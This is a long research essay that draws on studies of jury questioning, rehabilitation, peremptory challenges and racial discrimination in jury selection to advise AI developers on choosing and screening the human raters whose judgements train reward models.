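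Hiding the source should work better now that AI writing is harder to recognise. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read pairs of diagnostic discussions, one by an AI and one by a human expert. They identified the source correctly 26% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They also gave the AI's discussions higher marks, so they may have assumed that the better discussion was human.

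*MedCaseAgent* (2026) gave 32 clinicians five pairs of case reports each and found that most could not consistently identify the AI-written report. However, the researchers counted anyone with three or fewer correct answers as inconsistent, so a clinician who recognises AI writing 70% of the time would be counted as inconsistent nearly half the time. Some raters can probably identify AI output despite blinding, and those with strong feelings about AI may try hardest to do so.

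None of these experiments isolates the effect of a financial stake. An illustrator who has lost commissions to AI may object to it for the same reasons as a philosophy lecturer who has lost nothing. Researchers could separate financial interest from conviction by showing identically labelled images to working illustrators and to people with the same training who earn their living in other ways. No such study seems to have been published.

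### Raters who work for or against a developer

There also seems to be no evidence on how a developer's employees, or campaigners against it, rate its models. The closest comparison is with the FDA's outside experts, who were most likely to vote for a drug when the only company they advised was its sponsor. An employee's tie to one AI company is at least as exclusive, but she may also know its model well enough to criticize it more harshly than other raters would.

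A developer could cheaply test whether raters' ties to the company or opinions of it affect their judgements by giving employees, outsiders and known critics the same pairs of responses, with the company names correct for some raters, swapped for others and hidden for the rest. If employees favour whichever response carries their company's name, hiding the names will solve the problem. If they favour their company's responses even when the names are hidden, they may recognise the style or share the tastes that shaped the model, and the developer would need outside raters.

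### From the rater pool to the trained model

Suppose a pool contains two groups that disagree about a pair of responses. In the first group 88% prefer response A, and in the second 88% prefer B. If the first group makes up a share w of the pool, the proportion of ratings that favour A is

p = 0.88w + 0.12(1 − w)

and a reward model that fits these ratings will score A above B by ln(p/(1 − p)). With 90% of the pool in the first group, that gap is about 1.4. It falls to 0.6 at 70% and to zero at 50%, and at 40% the reward model scores B higher by 0.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk average preferences in a similar way to show how stressful working conditions might bias a whole workforce in one direction, though they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

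Training may then turn a narrow majority into near-uniform behaviour, because it pushes the model towards whichever response scores higher. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested 25 finished models and found that even on dilemmas that split human raters evenly, a typical model gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time. This doesn't prove that rater pools were responsible, because the researchers had told the models to commit to one option and nobody outside the companies knows who rated the training data.

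Ali and colleagues tested the effect of the rater pool by training seven small models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was 4.6 points. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. The direction of the emotional awareness results makes sense, since training changes a model less when raters already see plenty of emotional awareness in its replies.

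These effects are real but modest. Combining the raters' scores by majority vote instead of averaging them changed toxicity by about 7 points, twice as much as switching between male and female raters. The results also depend on an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored the trained models. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if it judges emotional awareness more like white liberals do, models trained on their ratings would have had an advantage.

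Ali and colleagues found no significant spill-over between toxicity and emotional awareness. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for instance, didn't change a model's emotional awareness. Training on other narrow preferences can have wider effects. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but usually in similar ways, and the coastal model did not become clearly more liberal than the Southern one. The training data didn't come from groups of raters, but the result suggests that a developer can't predict a model's politics from its raters' politics alone.

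A slanted model doesn't prove that its rater pool is slanted either. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective API, a popular automatic toxicity detector, gave anti-Black posts scores closer to those of raters with racist beliefs than to those of other raters. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that four small language models consistently diverged from the same demographic groups of raters across several moderation datasets. They think the likely cause is the text the models first learned language from, but the study can't rule out an effect of later training. To find out whether its raters are responsible, a developer would have to train copies of the same model on ratings from different parts of its pool and compare the copies.

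## Can questioning jurors reveal their bias or remove it?

A developer that wants to know its raters' leanings could ask them. Courts do this with prospective jurors during voir dire, and researchers have studied how much the answers reveal. They have also studied rehabilitation, in which a judge asks a juror who admits a bias to promise to set it aside.

### What courts ask, and what jurors admit

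Clayman and Fox (2025), in *Asking about bias*, analysed the questioning of jurors in five American trials and found that it typically had three stages. First, the judge named a circumstance that might bias someone, such as knowing a person involved in the case. Jurors in that position then raised their hands and explained. Finally, the judge asked each of them whether it would affect them at the trial. For example, when one woman said her husband was a deputy sheriff, the judge asked whether anything she had learned about his job might affect her ability to serve.

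Judges and lawyers in these trials asked 107 questions about jurors' own fairness or bias. They asked about bias almost three times as often as about fairness. Most of the bias questions didn't name bias directly, and half contained "any" or "anything", which suggests that the questioner expects the juror to have little to report. Clayman and Fox think this wording lets courts look for bias without offending people, but a juror could also take it as a hint that the right answer is no.

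*Fair Juries* (Diamond and Hans, 2023) describes a limited form of voir dire, used in some courts, in which the judge asks a whole group a few yes-or-no questions and relies on people to speak up. In a more expansive form, jurors may first fill in a questionnaire, and lawyers then ask them open-ended questions, sometimes in private.

Gregory Mize, a trial judge in Washington, D.C., wondered about the people who never answered yes to his group questions, so he began interviewing them one at a time. Most said the questions hadn't applied to them. But of 427 silent jurors in civil trials, 44 had something legally significant to report. One prospective juror in a car accident case had been in an accident the month before and still had a sore back. Another told Mize, "I'm the defendant's fiancée." In 27 of 30 criminal trials, his expanded questioning led to the removal of one to four people for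 cause.

These were mostly plain facts, which people could have reported by raising a hand, but they find it harder to report their own leanings. Before the trial of John Walker Lindh, the "American Taliban" captured in Afghanistan, researchers surveyed the public, and three-quarters of respondents said they could be fair jurors. One promised to be "more than fair", but also thought that Lindh was probably a traitor and that a not-guilty verdict would be very unacceptable.

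The judge has to decide whether to believe such promises. In *Judging Bias*, Rose and Diamond (2008) gave judges, lawyers and laypeople descriptions of prospective jurors who had an obvious reason for bias. One, in a drunk-driving case, had lost a niece to a drunk driver and joined a campaign against drunk driving. In some versions he ended by saying "I would be fair", and in others "I'm pretty sure I could be fair". Small changes of this kind affected judges' decisions about whom to remove, but had little effect on how biased lawyers and laypeople thought the jurors were.

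The judges did say that the average judge would remove most of these six jurors (5.4 on average). Judges in real courtrooms seem more trusting. In 13 felony trials that Rose had observed earlier, judges never dismissed prospective jurors for cause if they had promised to be fair. One such juror, in a rape trial, said she had been raped as a child. Plaintiff Magazine cites similar observations of 704 prospective jurors in California. The judges who answered Rose and Diamond may have been unusually careful, since only 27% of those contacted took part. Rejecting a juror on paper is also easier than telling someone in open court that you don't believe her.

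### General questions and specific ones

*The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation* (Salerno, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments that tested which questions predict jurors' decisions. The researchers paid 2,041 Mechanical Turk workers to act as jurors, using a different civil case in each experiment. The cases involved an insurer accused of handling a claim in bad faith, a doctor accused of missing a diagnosis, and a wrongful birth claim, in which parents allege that medical negligence denied them the chance to avoid having a child.

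The researchers randomly assigned participants to answer no questions, minimal questions, or extended questions. The minimal questions covered participants' previous experience of the law and whether they thought they were biased. The extended questions covered specific attitudes to lawsuits, the kinds of people and companies involved, and the law. The researchers also randomly chose who would go through rehabilitation. Everyone then read the case, decided who should win and how much money to award, and reported how biased they thought they had been.

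Most of the answers to the extended questions predicted these decisions, but demographics and answers to the minimal questions did not. *An Empirical Examination of Civil Voir Dire* (Campbell, Salerno and colleagues, 2020), an earlier working paper, reported the same research. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Hart, *Treat Truncated Voir Dire as Useless*, the minimal questions explained 0.6% of the variation in verdicts and 2% of the variation in damages, while the extended questions explained 20% and 19%. A longer list of questions always fits a set of verdicts somewhat better, but that probably explains little of so large a gap.

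Suppose a questionnaire divides jurors into two equal groups, one friendlier to the plaintiff (the person suing) than the other. If it explains 20% of the variation in verdicts, about 72% of the friendlier group and 28% of the other group will find for the plaintiff. If it explains 0.6%, the figures will be about 54% and 46%, which is barely better than chance. Predictions from even the better questionnaire would be wrong for more than a quarter of the people in each group, so it is a much better guide to a whole panel than to any one juror.

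Few participants admitted to a bias when asked about it in the minimal questions, and those who did were no more biased than the rest. The working paper found only a couple of odd demographic patterns, such as widowers awarding higher damages. Raters' attitudes to race likewise predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts far better than their sex did.

Some of the useful questions were not obviously relevant to the verdict. In a review for Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, Nora Freeman Engstrom notes that people opposed to noneconomic damages, such as payments for pain and suffering, were more than twice as likely to find for the defendant, though logically that opinion should affect only the size of an award. She also reports that 42% of participants gave answers suggesting they might have trouble following the law. They awarded about $853,000 less than respondents overall. A court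 that dismissed everyone like them would have to question about 21 people, on average, to seat a jury of 12.

### Promising to be fair

Salerno and colleagues did the rehabilitation with a short video. A judge told participants that they might hold views that could bias their judgments, then asked whether they could put those views aside and apply the law. Participants answered yes or no.

The video did not weaken the link between participants' attitudes and their decisions, but it made them more likely to say afterwards that they had been unbiased. This is worse than having no effect, because judges treat a juror's confidence as a sign of fairness. If rehabilitation also makes jurors more confident before the trial, it could keep biased people on the jury by making them sound fair.

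An earlier experiment seems more hopeful. In *The Effects of Rehabilitative Voir Dire on Juror Bias and Decision Making*, Crocker and Kovera (2010) had a judge question biased and unbiased mock jurors, using either standard or rehabilitative questions. The jurors then watched a video of a trial in which the defendant's mental state was at issue. Those asked the rehabilitative questions gave lower ratings of his guilt, and the questions also affected their attitudes to the insanity defence.

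But rehabilitation affected biased and unbiased jurors in much the same way. Suppose biased jurors would average 8 on a ten-point scale of guilt and unbiased jurors 6. If rehabilitation lowers everyone's rating by a point, the averages become 7 and 5, and the biased jurors are still two points harsher. A judge could narrow the gap by rehabilitating only the jurors who admit to a bias against the defendant, but that would work only because the shift happens to run against their bias. The same treatment would push a juror who already favoured the defendant further from the rest.

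*An investigation of the psychological processes involved in juror rehabilitation* (Crocker, 2010) gives further evidence that rehabilitation makes jurors more lenient but not more accurate. Crocker varied both the questioning and the strength of the evidence against the defendant. Rehabilitative instructions reduced guilty verdicts among both biased and unbiased jurors, but rehabilitation did not make jurors better at distinguishing strong evidence from weak.

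It isn't clear why unbiased jurors became more lenient. They may have guessed that the judge doubted the defendant's guilt. Crocker and Kovera tested something close to this in a second experiment and found that watching rehabilitation did not change what people thought the judge personally believed. Perhaps a reminder of the law makes everyone more cautious about convicting.

Crocker's second study shows that jurors who try to correct for their bias can overcorrect. Some participants read publicity about the case before the trial and others did not. Without rehabilitation, those who had read it thought the defendant was guiltier. When the questioning told jurors to suppress their bias, those who had read the publicity thought him less guilty than those who had not, evidently because they overestimated how much it was influencing them. Questioning that emphasised concentration instead of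 suppression left the original bias in place.

*Testing The Courts' Assumptions About Using Juror Rehabilitation* (Castrogiovanni, 2022) found that rehabilitation changed neither verdicts nor biased perceptions in a case about child sexual abuse, and biased participants remained more likely to vote guilty. Rehabilitation sometimes makes jurors more lenient, but none of these experiments shows that it reliably makes biased jurors decide like unbiased ones.

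### Jurors who have read the wrong article

Attitudes such as distrust of lawsuits are hard to study experimentally, because nobody knows how the same person would have voted without them. Pretrial publicity is easier to study, since researchers can choose who sees it. In *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias* (Robertson, Yokum and Palmer, 2019), half the participants read a very negative article about the defendant in a medical malpractice case, and the other half read an irrelevant article. The negative article was based on facts that the trial judge would have kept from the jury. Everyone then answered questions, taken from US Supreme Court guidance, about whether they could be impartial, and watched a 32-minute video of the trial.

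Participants who read the hostile article found against the defendant more often and awarded higher damages. The vast majority of participants said they would be impartial, and those who had read the hostile article were no more likely to admit bias than those who had read the irrelevant one. People who admitted bias were also no more likely than the others to find against the defendant. Even after the researchers excluded them, readers of the hostile article awarded much more for pain and suffering, which suggests that people did not reliably recognise their own bias.

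Robertson and colleagues explain this with a psychological account in which a person can correct a bias only if she is aware of it, wants to remove it, knows its direction and size, and can adjust her judgment by that amount. Crocker's jurors seem to have managed everything except judging the size. A juror who promises to be fair is predicting that she will do all of this during a trial she hasn't yet heard.

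People are usually better at noticing bias in others than in themselves, so Robertson and colleagues also asked participants whether the article they had read would bias *other* jurors. Participants readily said yes but insisted that they would be unaffected themselves. Asking about others avoids people's reluctance to admit their own bias, but it may not identify the jurors who are biased. Participants who had read the irrelevant article also suspected others more readily than themselves, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the question made screening more accurate.

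Gordon's *Improving the Accuracy of Juror Self-Reports of Bias* also found that jurors who had seen publicity overwhelmingly claimed to be impartial, but their verdicts showed its influence. Gordon tried but failed to reduce the pressure on them to give the expected answer. The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, cites a similar finding from a 1992 experiment by Dexter, Cutler and Moran, in which mock jurors who promised to disregard publicity still showed bias in their decisions.

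Robertson and colleagues suggest that courts could stop asking for these promises and instead exclude anyone who has seen the prejudicial story, knows someone in the case or has suffered the same kind of injury. Jurors can report such facts more reliably than they can predict their own reasoning, though Mize's experience shows they may need prompting. But in a notorious case, almost everyone in the area may have seen the story and would be excluded.

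### Asking for fairness too early

One such case was the murder trial of Stephen Hall in Kentucky. The psychologist and jury consultant Mykol Hamilton surveyed 400 local people for the defence, which wanted the trial moved, and 57% said they thought Hall was guilty. The judge refused to move the trial. When the court later questioned 44 prospective jurors individually, only 22% said they thought he was guilty, although 91% of both groups had heard about the case.

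Hamilton argues in The Jury Expert that the court had taught jurors to hide their opinions. The judge began every interview by talking about open-mindedness or the duty to presume innocence, before the juror had admitted to anything. Hamilton calls this "prehabilitation". The two groups weren't random samples of the same population, and some jurors may have changed their minds between the survey and the trial, but a difference of 35 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

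Hamilton and colleagues then examined 604 interviews from 11 high-profile trials and found that all 11 judges had opened with appeals to fairness. Eight of the prosecutors also made such appeals at some point in their questioning, and so did six of the defence lawyers, even though they had the most to gain from exposing jurors hostile to their clients. Clayman and Fox give a somewhat better impression of routine trials, where some judges began the questioning by saying that personal biases are common and natural.

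An experiment by Hamilton and colleagues provides firmer evidence that the judge's introduction matters. They hired actors to play a judge and lawyers in a mock jury selection. Participants were significantly more likely to admit bias against the defendant when the judge said that there were no right or wrong answers and mentioned no duty except to be honest. Judges may need to be especially careful, because research by Jones (1987), cited by JD Supra, suggests that jurors adjust their answers more for a judge than for a lawyer.

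The wording of the question also affects how many people admit bias. In another article for The Jury Expert, Hamilton and Kate Zephyrhawke report a telephone survey about a Kentucky murder case, in which 311 people who knew of the case heard randomly chosen versions of two statements. Asked whether they would be able to put aside their current opinions about the crime, 21% expressed doubt, but 52% agreed when the statement was that they might have some trouble doing so.

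Hamilton and Zephyrhawke conclude that about a third of prospective jurors would misrepresent themselves if asked the traditional question of whether they could put their opinions aside. That conclusion is too strong, because a person can honestly believe both that she could put her opinions aside and that it might be difficult. People also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. This would lower the share who appear biased when the statement is that they could put their opinions aside, and raise it when the statement is that doing so might be difficult.

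The other statement is a better test because two of its versions differed only in the final phrase. While 4% doubted that they could assume the defendant was "innocent until proven guilty beyond a reasonable doubt", 22% doubted that they could assume he was "not guilty". A general tendency to agree with statements can't explain that difference. People seem to agree automatically with the familiar phrase, though it may also be a slightly weaker commitment.

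These results don't show that the extra admissions were accurate, because the survey respondents never judged a case. In Robertson and colleagues' experiment, admitting bias was unrelated to the verdict. Making it easier to admit bias may help a court learn more about jurors' opinions, but the court shouldn't assume that the people who admit it are the most biased.

### Paid participants and real juries

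Ross (2024) points out in *Mock juries, real trials* that legal and institutional obstacles make it almost impossible to study live criminal deliberations. Researchers have to use indirect methods, all of them open to criticism, and some of the best-known research programmes have reached opposite conclusions.

Salerno and colleagues' participants read a case online and knew that nobody would win or lose money because of their decisions. At a real trial, jurors may hear several days of testimony between the questioning and the verdict, and then have to persuade one another. The testimony and the discussion could both weaken the influence of jurors' attitudes. The online participants also judged the case soon after describing their attitudes, and may have tried to be consistent with what they had said. So answers to extended questions may well explain less than 20% of the variation in real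 jurors' votes.

The comparison between general and specific questions is more trustworthy, because both groups of participants judged the same cases under the same artificial conditions. The rehabilitation result is less certain, because a short video is a weak imitation of a judge questioning one person in front of a full courtroom. Real questioning might make jurors try harder to be fair, or it might only make them more anxious to say they will be.

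We have better reason to believe that general questions fail in real courts, because some of the evidence comes from real jurors. Dale Broeder, a member of the Chicago Jury Project that began in the 1950s, interviewed 225 people after they had served on juries and found that a number of them had not told the court things that bore on their ability to be fair. People in a courtroom probably have more reason to hide a bias than an anonymous online worker does. Some jurors exaggerate their bias to escape jury service, but Clayman and Fox report that legal consultants consider the wish to look fair a bigger problem.

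The artificial conditions matter less for AI developers, because they are closer to a rater's conditions than to a real juror's. Salerno and colleagues found their participants on Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic found many of its early raters. Much of a rater's work is also reading text on a screen and giving a verdict with no visible consequences.

A developer's questionnaire should therefore ask about specific attitudes that bear on the material, such as whether doctors give babies too many vaccines at once, rather than whether the rater can be fair. The developer should ask these questions before mentioning the importance of impartiality, and shouldn't treat a rater's promise to set an opinion aside as evidence that she has done so.

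## Does choosing and removing jurors change verdicts?

Judges use prospective jurors' answers to decide whom to remove for cause, and lawyers use them to decide whom to remove with peremptory challenges. Researchers have tested how well lawyers and consultants predict jurors' votes, and whether removing prospective jurors changes the verdict.

### What each side wants

Scientific jury selection usually starts long before the trial. Consultants telephone members of the public to ask how they feel about the kind of crime involved (Diamond, 1990, *Scientific Jury Selection*). They then work out which characteristics are associated with each verdict, and the lawyers look for those characteristics in prospective jurors.

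The American Society of Trial Consultants prefers to call this "deselecting" jurors. Its *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (2022) describes the process as removing people whom a party thinks can't be impartial. But each side wants the jurors who are most biased in its favour, and courts rely on the opposing side to remove them. The Supreme Court has said that this eliminates "extremes of partiality on both sides".

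Even if lawyers could identify jurors' leanings perfectly, their choices might not produce a balanced jury. Suppose 22 of 36 prospective jurors lean towards conviction and 14 towards acquittal, and each side can remove 12. The prosecutor removes the 12 most inclined to acquit, and the defence removes the 12 most inclined to convict. Of the 12 jurors left, ten lean towards conviction and two towards acquittal. The removals eliminate the extremes, but they also reduce the minority from 39% of the pool to 17% of the jury.

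*Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts* (Ford, 2010) reaches the same conclusion with more elaborate models. Peremptory challenges favour people near the middle of the pool, which makes each jury less diverse. They also make juries from the same community differ more from one another. If the next pool happened to split 14 to 22, its jury would have ten members leaning towards acquittal instead of two. Ford therefore expects verdicts to be less reliable than those of randomly chosen juries.

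Removal by only one side is worse. If only the prosecutor could remove people, the remaining 24 would split 22 to 2. A developer that drops raters for disagreeing with its staff is in the prosecutor's position, because nobody removes the raters who agree with the staff too readily.

### How well can anyone predict a juror's vote?

In the experiments on jury questioning, answers to specific questions about attitudes explained about 20% of the variation in mock jurors' verdicts, and answers to general questions explained almost none. Consultants claim to do better than a questionnaire alone, but there is little good evidence either way. Diamond judged their success modest and found that researchers had been unable to produce a profile of a favourable juror that worked across cases. A later review, *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*, concluded that the method may have some value but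 that flaws in the research prevent a clear answer. Consultants also do much of their research privately for paying clients. Heise and Heise (2026), in *Jury Consultants and Empirical Social Science*, argue that this work should still face demands for transparency because it is meant to influence trials.

Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, ran one of the few direct tests. They had 410 online mock jurors answer a questionnaire about their background and attitudes, read a summary of a wrongful-dismissal case and give a verdict. Three professional consultants read the questionnaires and the case materials, then predicted whether each juror would favour the employee (the plaintiff) or the employer. The researchers also trained two algorithms on 273 jurors and tested them on the other 137. One was a random forest, which combines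 the predictions of many decision trees. The other was nearest neighbours, which predicts that a juror will give the same verdict as the jurors with the most similar answers.

The consultants' majority vote was right for 69.3% of the 137 test jurors. The paper's figures for precision (how many of the predicted plaintiff jurors really favoured the plaintiff) and recall (how many of the real ones the consultants found) imply that 78 jurors favoured the plaintiff. Someone who guessed "plaintiff" every time would therefore have been right 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

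The table also shows two other measures calculated from the same figures. One is the share of the variation in verdicts that the predictions explain, which is the squared correlation between predictions and verdicts. The other is how much a plaintiff's lawyer benefits from removing six people predicted to favour the employer.

| Method | Correct out of 137 | Variation in verdicts explained | Real employer-leaning jurors among the six removed |
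|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "plaintiff" (remove six at random) | 78 (57%) | 0% | 2.6 |
| Three consultants | 95 (69.3%) | 14% | 3.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 109 (79.6%) | 34% | 4.9 |
| Random forest | 112 (81.8%) | 39% | 4.8 |

So with the consultants' advice, the lawyer would have removed about one more hostile juror than by removing six people at random. The employer's lawyer could do much the same in return.

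The random forest's advantage over the consultants is harder to interpret. The algorithms had learned from 273 verdicts in the same case, which the consultants had apparently not seen, although Murthy and colleagues say both had identical information. The consultants might have done much better after studying those verdicts. A litigant could get such data only by running a large mock trial first. The researchers also excluded anyone who chose neither side, and those people were probably the hardest to predict.

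Two other results are useful for choosing raters. Adding demographic information, including race and gender, to the attitude questions left both algorithms' accuracy exactly the same. The three consultants agreed closely with one another (kappa = 0.76) but were wrong about almost a third of the jurors. They probably relied on similar assumptions about people, in which case a fourth wouldn't have helped much.

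### The jurors whom lawyers removed

Predicting votes is useful only if lawyers remove the right people. The best-known test of this took place in the federal court in Chicago, where Hans Zeisel and Shari Seidman Diamond assembled mock juries for 12 real criminal trials and published the results in 1978. According to Ford, half of the mock jurors were people the lawyers had removed with peremptory challenges. The other half were chosen at random from prospective jurors who had never been questioned. The mock jurors sat through the trials and deliberated, and the researchers compared their votes with those of the real juries to estimate how each case would have gone if the lawyers had removed nobody.

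Zeisel and Diamond scored the lawyers' use of challenges on a scale from −100, for removing the jurors most favourable to their own side, to +100, for removing the most hostile. Prosecutors averaged −0.5, about what they would have scored by removing jurors at random. Defence lawyers averaged +17, but Ford calculates that an average this far from zero would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

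Individual trials differed widely from the averages. Prosecutors' scores ranged from −61 to +62 and defence lawyers' from −62 to +48. When one side did well and the other badly, the removals could change the jury a great deal. In two of the 12 trials, they cut the estimated chance of a guilty verdict by 30 and 72 percentage points. Both juries acquitted, and the judge thought both verdicts were without merit. In one of those trials, a jury chosen without challenges would have started with eight votes to convict and four to acquit, but the real jury started with four to convict and eight to acquit.

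Removing jurors probably changes some verdicts, even though lawyers aren't reliably good at choosing whom to remove. Twelve trials are too few to show how often this happens. The mock jurors also knew that nobody would go to prison because of their votes, which may have made them more willing to convict.

Other research supports the finding that lawyers mostly guess. Ford describes a study by Michael Finkelstein and Bruce Levin of 16 federal criminal trials in New York, in which both sides submitted their challenges at the same time and often removed the same person. A juror can't be unusually bad for both sides, so at least one of the lawyers must have misjudged that juror. Finkelstein and Levin concluded that almost all the challenges were guesses.

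In most American courts, lawyers also have to decide whether to remove a juror without knowing who the replacement will be. Ford quotes a trade newspaper's story about a North Carolina lawyer in a malpractice case against a cardiologist. He removed a nurse and got a physician's husband, then removed the husband and got a cardiology student. By then he had no challenges left and wanted the nurse back.

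Under the alternative, called the struck-jury system, lawyers question the whole pool before removing anyone. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (Moro and Van der Linden, 2020) compares the two procedures using a model in which each juror has some probability of voting to convict. Conviction requires a unanimous vote, so the chance of conviction is the product of the 12 probabilities. If every juror has a 95% chance of voting guilty, the jury convicts 54% of the time. Replacing one juror with someone who has a 50% chance lowers that to 28%. Extreme jurors therefore matter a great deal in this model, though it leaves out the pressure that 11 people can put on one during deliberation.

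The struck-jury system is better at removing extreme jurors than a system that replaces jurors one at a time, but it also tends to remove more members of a minority whose views differ from the majority's. Moro and Van der Linden fitted their model to jury-selection records from Mississippi trials with Black defendants. They estimate that replacing jurors one at a time would raise the number of Black jurors by about 4% and lower the conviction rate by about 8 percentage points. A developer that drops the raters with the most unusual scores faces a similar tradeoff, because many of those raters may belong to the same small group.

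### Removals and race

Lawyers remove jurors at different rates depending on race. *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of death-penalty trials in North Carolina in which prosecutors removed 52.6% of eligible Black jurors and 25.7% of the others. Defence lawyers tend to do the opposite. The two sides' removals may offset each other, leaving the jury's racial make-up unchanged.

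*Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (Diamond, Peery and colleagues, 2009) analysed 277 civil trials. Diamond and Hans report that defendants' lawyers removed about 25% of the Black men available and 13% of the other men. Plaintiffs' lawyers disproportionately removed white people, and the challenges had no overall effect on the juries' racial make-up.

Jury size mattered much more. If a group makes up 10% of the pool, a random jury of six will include none of its members 53% of the time, compared with 28% for a jury of 12. Diamond and colleagues recommend returning to 12-person juries as the most effective way to promote diversity. A developer with a small panel might likewise gain more from doubling the panel than from refining the rules for choosing its members.

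Diversity can also affect how jurors work. In an experiment by Samuel Sommers that Diamond and Hans describe, racially mixed mock juries deliberated longer than all-white ones and discussed the case more accurately. Much of the improvement came from the white jurors, who made fewer factual mistakes when Black jurors were present. Raters who score answers alone wouldn't get this benefit, even if the pool were diverse.

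Removals can change verdicts without changing a jury's racial make-up. In *Jury Discrimination in Criminal Trials*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010) point out that lawyers may replace one white juror with another who is more lenient or stricter, and the records would show no difference. They studied every felony trial in Sarasota County, Florida, over about five years. Fewer than 4% of the county's eligible jurors were Black, so about half the pools included no Black person. Whether a pool included one depended mainly on who happened to be called that day.

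| Black people in the jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| At least one | 72–74% | 72–74% |
| Two or more | 77% | 86% |

Juries from mixed pools convicted fewer Black defendants and more white ones, so they were not simply more lenient. Anwar and colleagues put the probability that this pattern is real at roughly 86%, so it is far from certain.

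When the pool included Black people, Black defendants fared better than white ones, even when no Black person ended up on the jury. One possible reason is that a prosecutor who uses a challenge to remove a Black juror has one fewer left to remove a lenient white juror.

### Batson v. Kentucky and its successors

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors can't remove jurors because of their race. Later decisions extended the rule to sex, to defence lawyers and to civil trials. A lawyer who objects to a removal must first show some reason to suspect discrimination. The other lawyer must then give a neutral reason for the removal, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine.

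The second step is very easy to pass, because the Court later held that the reason needn't be plausible. To reject the reason, a judge more or less has to call the lawyer a liar. McMurdie and colleagues report that by 2010, more than 100 defendants in Tennessee had raised such objections at trial and on appeal without getting a conviction reversed.

Some lawyers may sincerely believe the neutral reasons they give for removing jurors. Diamond and Hans describe an experiment in which practising lawyers played a prosecutor in the trial of a Black man accused of robbery and assault. They had to remove one of two jurors, a journalist who had written about police misconduct or an executive who doubted forensic evidence. When photographs showed the journalist as Black and the executive as white, 79% removed the journalist. When the races were swapped, only 43% did. Participants seldom mentioned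 race, and instead cited the police stories or the doubts about forensics. Developers should watch for race influencing decisions in the same way when staff use their judgment to drop raters, since nearly everyone's record contains something that would justify removing them.

The Supreme Court was still correcting basic failures in jury selection in 2026. A Mississippi prosecutor had used peremptory challenges on four of the five Black prospective jurors in the murder trial of Terry Pitchford, who is Black. When the defence objected, the trial judge asked the prosecutor for race-neutral reasons (Denning 2026, *Case Summary*) but never gave the defence a proper chance to rebut them. The Court ruled five to four that the judge had left out the third step (JURIST, *US Supreme Court rules Mississippi inmate's jury bias claim was wrongly dismissed*).

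Several states have gone further than *Batson*. In Washington, a judge must block a removal if an informed observer could see race as a factor, whether or not the lawyer intended to discriminate. Washington also presumes that certain reasons for removing a juror are invalid, including that the juror distrusts the police or lives in a high-crime neighbourhood. California and Connecticut have similar rules.

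These lists are sensible because some attitudes are much more common in some racial groups than in others, so a lawyer can remove most of a group without mentioning race. But Diamond and Hans point out that such an attitude may also be relevant to the case. If someone is suing a police officer, a juror's distrust of the police could well affect her verdict. Developers will run into this problem too. Screening out raters who distrust doctors might improve a set of medical labels, but it could also remove many people from communities that doctors have treated badly.

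### Arizona without peremptory challenges

Britain abolished peremptory challenges in 1988 and Canada in 2019. In 2022 Arizona became the first American state to do so, which gave researchers a chance to study the effects.

In 2019, 80% of jurors in Arizona's Maricopa County were white, compared with 59.8% of residents, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Jury Selection Changes in Arizona Lead to More Representative Juries*. Some of that gap must have arisen before jury selection, for instance because not every resident is eligible to serve. McMurdie and colleagues compared 2022 with 2019 and found more jurors from minorities after the change, with no surge in trial length, mistrials or convictions. However, the pandemic fell between those years, and one of the researchers, a judge, had petitioned for the change.

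In *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, Halper and Kashner (2024) compared Hispanic defendants with others facing the same charges in Maricopa County, before and after Arizona ended peremptory challenges in 2022. They used New Mexico, which kept the challenges, as a control. Before the change, Hispanic defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to be convicted at a jury trial. Afterwards, they were about 6 points less likely than others to be convicted. Compared with New Mexico, Hispanic defendants' relative likelihood of conviction fell by 13 points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 23 points.

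This is the most direct evidence that peremptory challenges change verdicts on a large scale, but it has weaknesses. Halper and Kashner inferred ethnicity from surnames and had no information about who sat on the juries. They found no change in trials decided by a judge alone and took this as a sign that juries were responsible, but there were too few of those trials to rule out a large change. Arizona's court working group had also recommended longer questionnaires, more open-ended questions and fewer attempts to talk jurors out of their biases, any of which might have affected verdicts.

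The gap also reversed instead of closing. Without knowing how strong the evidence was in each case, we can't tell whether the new juries were more accurate or just more lenient towards Hispanic defendants.

The American Society of Trial Consultants opposed abolishing peremptory challenges, arguing that lawyers need them to remove biased jurors whom the judge has wrongly kept. To prevent discrimination, it favors letting lawyers ask more questions and adopting rules like Washington's.

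The consultants have a stake in this, since they sell advice on whom to remove. But the research on jurors' promises to be fair suggests that judges do keep some biased jurors. The argument's weak point is its assumption that lawyers can identify these jurors, which the Chicago scores give little reason to believe. Better questions might help them do so. Diamond and Hans also see some value in peremptory challenges as a safety valve, and suggest limiting each side to six in ordinary criminal trials and three in civil ones.

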